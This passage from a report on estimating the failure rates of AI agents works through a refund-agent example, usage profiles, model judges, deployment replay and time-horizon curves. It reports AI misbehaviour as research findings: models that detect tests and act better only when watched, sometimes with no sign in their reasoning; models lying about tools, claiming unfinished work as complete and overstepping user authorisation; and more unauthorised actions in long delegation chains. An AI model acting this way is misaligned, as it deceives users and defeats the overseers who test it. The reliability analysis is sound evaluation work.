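or 0.295%. If hard tasks rise to 30% of use, the rate becomes

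0.70 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.0127

or 1.27%, more than four times as high. Repairs may not make up for a change like this. If the developers halved both failure probabilities while the mix shifted, the agent would still fail on 0.635% of tasks, about twice as often as before. A growth model fitted to tests with the old mix would show the failure rate halving.

### Why the mix of tasks changes

People have good reason to give a better agent harder work. Once the refund agent rarely makes mistakes on whole-order returns, the shop may let it take on the disputed deliveries that employees used to handle. AI companies encourage this. OpenAI told users of GPT-6 Astra that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Part of its evidence was a new test of whether a model goes beyond what its user authorised when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6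 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. But the test was based on one known incident, so it can't show how often Astra will overstep in the harder work that users now give it.

The mix can also shift the other way. If customers learn that the agent mishandles bundle returns and start phoning the shop instead, its failure rate will fall even though it handles them no better than before.

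Attackers are a different problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the refund agent pay for an item that nobody returned, and honest customers use it once in a million tasks. Random testing would almost never reveal the weakness, and at that frequency it would hardly matter. If someone posts the phrase online and fraudsters use it in 1% of tasks, the failure rate rises by one percentage point. The developers can block the phrase, but the fraudsters will then look for others. Growth models assume that a repair leaves the rates of the remaining faults unchanged, but here each repair gives attackers a reason to exploit those faults. Zhao therefore recommends a separate security argument, based on adversarial tests and worst-case reasoning, alongside any claim about reliability.

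### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao argues that a language model's reliability can be defined only for specified users under specified conditions. For example, two shops could run the same refund agent, with the payment tool repaired and the failure probabilities from the first section's table. If one shop sells no bundles, and 85% of its requests are whole-order returns and 15% concern late or damaged deliveries, the agent would fail on about 0.7% of tasks. If bundles account for 40% of the other shop's requests and late or damaged deliveries for 10%, it would fail on about 3.5%.

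The shops may also count different outcomes as failures. If the agent passes 5% of requests to an employee and only one shop counts these as failures, the two failure rates could be five percentage points apart even if their customers were identical.

Zhao suggests that a reliability claim should name the user population, the version of the service, the unit of use, the failures it covers and the required level of confidence. In an example about a billing assistant, the unit of use is one dispute, from the customer's request to an answer, a handover or an abandoned conversation. The claim covers only serious failures, such as disclosing private account details or falsely reporting that a problem is solved. The refund agent's unpaid bundle returns would count as serious failures under this definition, but a curt reply would not.

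Testing every user group separately would be expensive. Zhao proposes partly pooling data from small groups with data from larger ones, and using a range of plausible profiles when the exact one is unknown. For the agent at the start of this section, an assessor who knew only that hard tasks made up between 5% and 30% of use could report a failure rate between 0.295% and 1.27%. To report a single rate, the assessor would have to guess the share of hard tasks.

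### How HIP-LLM combines tests, usage and prior beliefs

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents HIP-LLM, a statistical model that uses several of these ideas. An assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and then into subdomains. The model estimates the probability of success in each subdomain and combines the estimates, weighting each by how often users need that kind of task.

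Within a domain, results in one subdomain influence the estimates for the others. Let μ be the typical success probability in the domain and ν a measure of how closely its subdomains resemble one another. If the system succeeds on *C* of *N* tests in a subdomain, and μ and ν are known, the estimated success probability there is

(*C* + μν)/(*N* + ν)

So pooling has the same effect as adding ν tests, of which a proportion μ succeeded. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 37 of 40 bundle returns, a failure rate of 7.5%, and typically succeeds on 98% of refund tasks. With ν = 30, the estimated failure rate for bundle returns is 5.1%, and with ν = 100 it is 3.6%. Pooling helps when a subdomain's poor result is due to bad luck. In this example, the agent's true failure rate on bundle returns is 7.5%, so pooling makes the estimate worse.

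The assessor doesn't know μ and ν, so HIP-LLM gives each a probability distribution. The distribution for μ has constants *a* and *b*, and the one for ν has *c* and *d*. Ordinary Bayesian analysis would require one value for each constant, but HIP-LLM accepts a range, which is what "imprecise" means here. It repeats the calculation for many combinations within the ranges, 160 per domain in most of the experiments, and reports the highest and lowest results. If two experts' beliefs both fall within the ranges, the analysis covers both. The gap between the highest and lowest results shows how much the conclusion depends on whose beliefs are right.

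Finally, the model weights the subdomains within each domain, and then the domains:

*p*ᵢ = Σ Ωᵢⱼθᵢⱼ, *p* = Σ *W*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here θᵢⱼ is the success probability in subdomain *j* of domain *i*, and Ωᵢⱼ and *W*ᵢ are shares of use. The assessor can enter these shares as fixed numbers, or as probability distributions if the profile is uncertain. The paper's theorems and experiments use fixed shares.

In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of yes/no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55.2% of questions from high-school reading exams. At these scores, it would fail about 13% of the time if exam questions made up 10% of use, and about 41% if they made up 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change would raise its failure rate only from about 11% to 15%. A user who doesn't know the future mix of tasks might prefer a model whose accuracy varies less between them.

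HIP-LLM also gives the probability of completing the next *n* tasks without a failure, allowing for uncertainty about the failure rate. The first section gave the refund agent a 13% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, assuming a failure rate of exactly 2%. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the average is still 2%, but the chance rises to 21%.

The evidence that HIP-LLM estimates failure rates more accurately than simpler methods is weak. With small samples of simulated data, where the true success rate was 58.6%, all the methods gave estimates of around 57% to 58%. The preprint's large-sample results contain an error. In two of three cases, HIP-LLM's range of medians lies outside its 90% interval, which is impossible. The method's main advantage is that it requires the assessor to state the usage profile and prior beliefs openly.

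The model assumes that domains are independent, that the scoring is right, and that tasks are independent draws from the profile. The last assumption holds if each task starts in a new session with no memory. The paper advises against extending the method to agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. The refund agent keeps notes on customers, so a wrong note from one conversation could cause failures in several later ones.

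### Correcting for too many hard tests

Developers can test a larger share of hard tasks than users bring if they weight the results by each kind of task's share of use, as in the first section. Suppose the developers of the agent from the start of this section run 1,000 routine tasks and 1,000 hard ones. They should expect one routine task and 40 hard ones to fail, or 2.05% of all tests. Weighting corrects this to the true failure rate of 0.295%. If hard tasks later rise to 30% of use, the developers can change the weights and estimate the new failure rate, 1.27%, from the same tests.

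Oversampling hard tasks can also make the estimate more precise, but only up to a point. With 2,000 tests drawn from the profile, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 0.12 percentage points. It falls to 0.10 with 1,000 routine and 1,000 hard tests, and to 0.09 with 1,500 routine and 500 hard tests. It rises to 0.21 with 200 routine and 1,800 hard tests, because so few tests cover the routine tasks that make up most of the use. A team looking for faults might well choose this last mix, even though it gives the least precise estimate of the four.

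Weighting fails when testers leave out a kind of task or choose cases by hunch, as the first section explained, and also when the categories are too broad. If the developers take their hard tests from old complaints, and the agent fails 8% of those tests but only 4% of hard tasks in use, the weighted estimate is 0.495%. This is too high, even though the weights are correct. Running more tests from the same source would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

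Benchmarks have the same problem, and researchers disagree about how far benchmark results can support claims about reliability. The journal version of *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* states that benchmarks cannot be used to support such claims. Zhao, one of its authors, has since taken the milder view that a benchmark can contribute if its sampling matches the intended use or if a justified argument connects the two. This view seems right, although for most agents nobody has yet made such an argument.

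### When the judge is wrong

Even a perfectly representative set of tasks gives the wrong failure rate if the oracle makes mistakes. Developers often use a language model as the judge because people are too slow to read thousands of conversations. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *c* the share of failures that the judge catches, and *a* the share of successes that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate is then

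*m* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly marks 2% of successes. This may sound like a good judge, but it reports

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288

or nearly 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the failures it reports are false alarms. A more lenient judge that catches 60% of failures and marks only 0.1% of successes would report 0.7%.

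False alarms also hide improvement. If repairs halve the true failure rate to 0.5%, the first judge's measured rate falls only from 2.88% to 2.44%. A growth curve fitted to its results would appear to level off near 2%, and the developers might conclude that the remaining failures could not be fixed.

If the developers know *c* and *a*, they can recover the true rate:

*p* = (*m* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

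But small errors in *a* matter a lot when failures are rare. If the false alarm rate is 2%, an estimate from an audit of 1,000 known successes would typically be off by about 0.44 percentage points. That error alone could move the corrected failure rate from 1% to 0.5% or 1.5%.

People can instead check every task that the judge marks as a failure. In 10,000 tasks, they would read 288 conversations and find 90 real failures. The other ten real failures would be among the 9,712 tasks that the judge passed, and a random sample of 500 of these would more likely than not contain none of them. Removing the false alarms therefore takes fairly little work, but estimating how many failures the judge misses takes much more.

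The errors are also systematic. Zhao notes that model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from the same model as the judge. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, because comparing their verdicts can't reveal a bias they all share. If the refund agent and its judge misread the refund policy in the same way, the judge will approve the wrong payments.

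A judge may also get worse as agents improve. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and others in which models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often than other models, but avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. If a model judge overlooks them too, a new agent could appear more reliable partly because its mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing the refund agent's payments with the ledger avoids much of this problem, but someone still has to decide what the policy grants in unusual cases.

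### Models that recognise tests

A conventional program behaves differently in a test only if its inputs or environment differ in a way that affects how its code runs. A language model can infer from the style of a request that it is probably being tested, and behave differently as a result, even if no one programmed it to.

Current models can easily tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as one or the other. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily consider whether it is being tested while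 it works. In tests of alignment, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Models also seem to behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and fewer when researchers added it. Hobbhahn also reported that the share of cases with signs of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from one training run.

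Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of the tasks it thinks are tests and 2% of other tasks. If it thinks 99% of tests and 5% of real tasks are tests, its failure rate would be about 0.5% in testing and 1.9% in use. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. If retraining made the agent better at recognising tests, its measured failure rate would fall even if its behaviour in use stayed the same, and a growth model would treat the fall as improvement.

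This bias probably affects some failures more than others. The studies concern misconduct, such as deception, which a model may avoid when it expects someone to check. They give little reason to think the refund agent would calculate a bundle discount more accurately in a test, but it might be more careful to finish a payment it had promised.

Developers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test and changed its behaviour. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a study of the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found the model doing both without any sign of it in its reasoning. OpenAI also lists test recognition as a limitation of the alignment results in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra.

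Researchers have tried to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, or to remove the clues that cause it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its internal activity to make it act as it would in use. This worked on a habit they had deliberately trained into the model, but an unknown habit would be harder to find. *StealthEval* uses a language model to rewrite test prompts so that they resemble real requests. Developers who already have users can test with real requests instead.

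### Replaying real usage before release

Williams and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A grader model counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real conversations, and the researchers compared the results with their forecasts.

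Replaying real conversations is close to operational testing, since the tasks come from actual use. It also largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses. The previous rate is GPT-5.2's rate in real use, which serves as a simple baseline forecast.

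| Misbehaviour | Previous rate | Replay forecast | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have completed unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

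The replay correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, a change that could not have been predicted from the old rate. But it forecast only a twentieth of the cases in which the model used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replay forecast was within a factor of two of the observed rate for 15 of the 20 kinds, compared with 13 for the previous rate. On the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, replay did not beat the previous rate. It did come closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least half, and developers most need a forecast in such cases. As with Yim's service outages, a simple baseline is hard to beat when little changes.

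The researchers improved their method and made new forecasts when GPT-5.4 was already in use, but they finalized these forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected some of the baseline figures, which made replay look less impressive.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in the mix of requests. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live service. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in users' requests were therefore a smaller source of error for these successive chat models, but a release that gave the model new abilities could change the mix much more.

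The comparison can't reveal the grader's own mistakes, since the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. Even rare mistakes could matter because the rates are so low. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 acceptable responses, it would add about 10 cases per 100,000 to both figures, which is more than the whole observed rate for several of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These errors would make the forecast and the outcome agree more closely even though both were wrong. OpenAI also does not expect its replays to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

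Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change the world. A replayed refund agent must not send real payments, but it needs realistic responses from the payment tool. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then had another model try to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. The researchers used about 120,000 runs from OpenAI's own staff to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, but they did not report how those forecasts compared with its behaviour after release.

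The refund agent's developers could use the same approach with a copy of the ledger and a simulated payment service. They would also need to simulate the customer's later messages, because unpaid bundle returns only become failures when the conversation closes, and replaying a single response would miss them. They could then reweight the results for a harder mix of tasks. The developers have no agent conversations to replay for disputes that only employees have handled so far, so they would have to build those tests from the employees' records.

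## How failures accumulate over steps, tasks and cooperating agents

The refund agent's developers have counted every request as one task, whether it took five steps or fifty. A longer request gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so the developers need to choose a unit of exposure and find out how the chance of failure grows with task length.

### What plays the part of time

Suppose the agent makes a mistake it cannot undo on 0.1% of its steps. It then fails on about 0.5% of five-step requests and 4.9% of fifty-step disputes. If disputes become a larger share of its tasks, its failure rate per task will rise even though its failure rate per step stays the same.

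Developers can lower the failure rate per step by adding steps, even if the agent makes as many mistakes. If they make the agent read every order twice and this changes no outcomes, the rate falls but customers receive as many wrong refunds as before. Failures per hour are also misleading, because a faster server would increase them. A promise to the shop should be stated in failures per task, but the developers should also record each task's length so that they can tell whether the agent has become worse or the requests have become longer.

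The research organisation METR (2026) measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. This measure does not depend on an agent's speed or route, but it can be a poor guide to how much the agent has to do. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

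A survival curve plots an agent's chance of success against the length of a single task, and it is easy to confuse with a reliability growth curve. It describes an agent that stays the same, whereas a growth curve plots the failure rate against testing effort as developers repair the agent. In the earlier example, the refund agent's failure intensity fell from 5 to 1.84 per 1,000 tasks because its developers repaired it. By contrast, if its risk of error falls during a conversation, the risk is high again at the start of the next one.

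### A half-life for agents

METR summarises a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success declines around that point: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. The rate of failure at a given point, among runs that have survived so far, is called the hazard. With a constant hazard, the chance of completing a task of length *x* is

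*S*(*x*) = 2^(−*x*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is

*x*ₚ = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

which gives 0.32*h* for 80% success and 0.0145*h* for 99%.

The hazard would be constant if a task were a long chain of subtasks, all of which the agent had to get right, with the same independent risk of failure in each minute of work. Ord took the rough fit to METR's 170 tasks as indirect evidence that tasks have this structure and that agents seldom recover from mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The human results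 fit less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate was more than 20%.

### How well anyone knows the horizons

By March 2026, METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and the model had nearly exhausted it. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

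The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. One attempt to correct for this noise lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

Stronger models have appeared since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend over time is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis later that month, *Robustness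 check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that uncertainty about human completion times changed the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Different curves through the same middle

A 50% horizon says little about the high success rates that a shop needs. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape constant *k*:

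*S*(*x*) = 2^(−(*x*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). METR uses a third curve, 1/(1 + (*x*/*h*)^β), in which β controls how steeply success declines. When β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*, close to the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

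The table shows the longest task that an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could complete at each success rate.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 1.3 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 37 seconds |
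| 99.9% | 62 seconds | 43 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

With a shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 0.00086*h*, a seventeenth of the figure for a constant hazard. If a refund request takes an employee five minutes, the agent would fail on 0.5% of such requests under the constant hazard and 3.5% under the Weibull curve.

The data do not show which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and METR's curve fit better for seven. METR tested how well each curve predicted results on one held-out family of similar tasks at a time. Its own curve did best when all models shared one slope, but several others, including the Weibull, did nearly as well. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks.

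Results on easy tasks also affect the estimates for hard ones. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. The few failures on easy tasks had made the whole curve shallower, which raised the 50% horizon. A team that wants to know how often its agent fails on five-minute requests should test it on requests of that length.

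### Decay curves on other kinds of work

Khanal and colleagues measured how the success rates of ten open-weight models declined with task length. They completed 23,392 runs on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, using two scaffolds. The average success rates with the simpler scaffold were as follows.

| Human time | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
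| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for completed parts of a task, programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A single half-life for all three kinds of work would therefore be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a similar problem in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, although a constant hazard would make them fifteen times as risky.

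Khanal and colleagues conclude that success declines faster than a constant risk per step would predict, but their comparison does not support this. For the model Qwen3 30B, they predicted a 33% success rate on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes by raising its 75.8% success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. The observed rate was 22.2%. The fourth power assumes that the longer tasks are four times as long as the shortest ones, but by the study's own definitions they are at least six times as long, and a sixth power gives 19%. Measured in human time, the decline was if anything slower than a constant risk would predict.

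### Whether the risk really falls during a task

The hazard averaged over many tasks can fall with time even if it doesn't fall on any single task, so a falling average may not mean that agents become less likely to fail once they are past the start of a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The average hazard is about 0.38 per hour at the start and 0.07 after ten hours, because almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks. The Littlewood model's failure intensity falls between failures for the same reason.

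Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any curve of METR's form with β at or below 1, or any Weibull curve with a shape parameter at or below 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant or even rising hazard. Measuring the curve more precisely would therefore not show how the hazard changes within a task.

Under some assumptions, repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard rises during a task, the chance that both short runs succeed will instead match the chance of success on a task shorter than two hours. Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard.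 In one version of the data, nine of ten leading models appeared to have a rising hazard, but none clearly did when the analysis covered only tasks that METR had timed people on.

The test also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Ruiqi Zhao checked a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, where each answer feeds into the next. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with longer chains. The biggest single cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens.

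This result undermines the idea that a long task is like several short ones in a row, although the models are small and the tasks are not agent tasks. Khanal and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first part of a task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They attribute the increase to errors that cause further errors, but the earlier result suggests that long tasks might simply be harder from the start.

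### Following a run from step to step

A survival curve uses only the outcome of each run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a method that also uses the steps, by turning an agent's logs into a Markov chain. The method describes each step by features such as the tool called, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It then groups similar steps into states and counts how often each state leads to another state, to success, or to failure. It adds one to every count before dividing by the totals, so that a transition missing from a small log isn't given zero probability.

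Suppose this gives two states for the refund agent, with these invented probabilities for the next step.

| Current state | Checking the order | Paying | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking the order | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Paying | 0.10 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Let *Q* be the matrix of probabilities of moving between the two working states, *r* the column of probabilities of moving to success, and *e* a row with a 1 for the starting state and a 0 for the other. The chance of success within *d* steps is

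*R*(*d*) = *e*(*I* + *Q* + *Q*² + … + *Q*^(*d*−1))*r* = *e*(*I* − *Q*^*d*)(*I* − *Q*)^(−1)*r*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Each power of *Q* accounts for runs that spend that many steps moving between working states before they succeed. A run that starts by checking the order succeeds within two steps 70% of the time, within three 84%, within four 93%, and eventually 97.5%.

The developers can also use the chain to estimate the effect of a repair before testing it. If they eliminated failures at the payment step and those runs succeeded instead, the eventual success rate would rise to 98.6%. This assumes the repair leaves every other probability unchanged, which is more plausible for a code fix than for a new prompt.

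A Markov chain predicts the next state from the current state alone, but a language model's next action can depend on the whole conversation. An agent that misread the order is more likely to pay the wrong amount, yet its log may look the same as that of an agent that read it correctly until the payment goes out. The method therefore includes two checks. One tests whether knowing the state before the current one improves the prediction of the next, and the other tests whether the chain predicts how many steps successful runs take. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which the next state depended on more than the current one, the step-count check detected nothing, while the check on earlier states rejected the simple chain every time.

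In the main validation, the method fitted chains to 200 runs from each of seven simulated agent frameworks and predicted the success curves of 200 others. The largest error at any number of steps was 5.3 percentage points. The simulated runs were generated by Markov chains, so the test shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists. Whether real agents behave like Markov chains remains untested.

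### The link with the Goel-Okumoto curve

The Goel-Okumoto limit mentioned earlier comes from a chain with one working state, in which each step ends in success with probability μ and in failure with probability ε. For this chain,

*R*(*d*) = μ/(μ + ε) × (1 − (1 − μ − ε)^*d*)

If both probabilities are small and failures are much rarer than successes, this approaches 1 − e^(−μ*d*), which has the same form as *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) with *a* = 1.

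The Goel-Okumoto curve gives the expected number of faults that testers have found and removed, while the chain's curve gives the probability that a single run has succeeded by step *d*. In the limit, no run fails. An agent with a 2% chance of finishing at each step finishes about 64% of its runs by step 50 and 87% by step 100. The curve flattens because fewer runs are left to finish, so the limit gives no reason to expect an agent's failure rate to fall during testing.

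### Mistakes that depend on earlier mistakes

The simplest way to estimate a task's success rate is to multiply the success rates of its steps. If the refund agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, a dispute takes 20 steps, and the mistakes are independent, the success rate is 0.99^20, or about 82%. This estimate is too low if the agent can recover. If it notices and corrects 80% of its mistakes before they do harm, it would complete about 96% of the disputes.

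Multiplying per-step success rates also underestimates task success when mistakes cluster in certain conversations. Suppose 90% of disputes are clear, with mistakes on 0.1% of steps, and 10% are confusing, with mistakes on 9.1%. The average is still 1% per step, but the agent now completes about 90% of disputes, because most of its mistakes fall in conversations it would have failed anyway.

Developers who measure each step in short tests can make the opposite error and forecast too much success on long tasks. In one of Ruiqi Zhao's experiments, 1.8% of the Qwen3-8B runs that were still correct before step 19 failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, but 13.4% did when it continued to step 48. Multiplying the success rates from the short task would have given far too high a forecast for the long one. The second half of the long task was riskier still. In Zhao's first experiment,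 the success rate over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had carried the same risk as the first half.

When Ruiqi Zhao gave the model the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task. The refund agent's developers could also split a long dispute into parts, but they would need a way to verify each part's result before starting the next. A ledger can confirm a payment but not whether the agent understood the customer's complaint.

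### Agents that check or rely on one another

The same question arises when several agents share the work. Suppose the shop uses two agents that each fail on 2% of tasks. In one arrangement, the first decides what the policy allows and the second makes the payment, so both must succeed. In another, each works out the refund separately and an employee settles any disagreement, so a wrong payment goes out only if both make the same mistake. The table gives the failure rates, assuming the agents make the same mistake whenever both fail.

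| Arrangement | Never fail on the same task | Fail independently | Always fail on the same tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both must succeed | 4% | 3.96% | 2% |
| One success is enough | 0% | 0.04% | 2% |

Assuming that two agents fail independently can overstate the failure rate by at most a factor of two when both must succeed, but it can understate the rate fiftyfold when one success is enough. Developers usually add a second agent to cover for the first one's failures, so they should be most suspicious of multiplying the two failure rates in that case.

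Agents that share a model are likely to share mistakes. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently. Failures were also correlated across repeated runs of a single model in a retail customer service test cited by Khanal and colleagues. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if attempts were independent. Because the failures were concentrated on certain tasks, a second copy of the model would have succeeded in fewer of the failed cases than its average success rate suggests.

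Handoffs create another kind of dependence. Suppose the payment agent succeeds on 98% of tasks when it receives the full conversation, but on only 93% when it receives the first agent's summary. The pair then succeeds on 0.98 × 0.93, or 91%, of tasks instead of the 96% that separate tests would suggest. Pan and colleagues note that an agent that adds no new information only reprocesses what others have found and may lose important details. They also report that in some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even though the agents completed more of their tasks. Counting only unfinished tasks as failures would therefore make the longer chains look more reliable.

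Adding a reviewer might change how the first agent works. If it is told in its prompt that another agent will check the refund, it may check the ledger less often, in which case its failure rate from earlier tests will no longer apply.

The developers can measure the dependence by running both agents on the same 1,000 tasks in the arrangement they intend to use. If each agent fails on 20 tasks and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same task 0.4 times on average. Five shared failures would put the rate at 0.5%, more than twelve times the 0.04% expected under independence. Estimating such a small rate precisely takes many more tasks, but even this test would show that the second agent provides much less protection than it would if failures were independent.

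## What failure rate can be claimed before deployment

Before the shop deploys the refund agent, its developers have to freeze one version, with a fixed model, prompt, tools and checks, and state how often it will fail. The shop needs an upper limit on that version's failure rate and a reason to trust the limit, not just an estimate. If the agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, its estimated failure rate is zero, which isn't credible.

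### Tests without a failure

Suppose the frozen version completes *n* independent tasks from the operational profile, and a perfect oracle finds no failures. As with the reruns after a repair, the developers can rule out a failure rate *p* with 95% confidence once (1 − *p*)^*n* is below 5%, so they need

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The number of clean tasks needed to claim a failure rate of at most *p* with 95% confidence is close to 3/*p*. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 clean tasks, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular agent is within the limit also depends on what the developers had reason to believe before the test.

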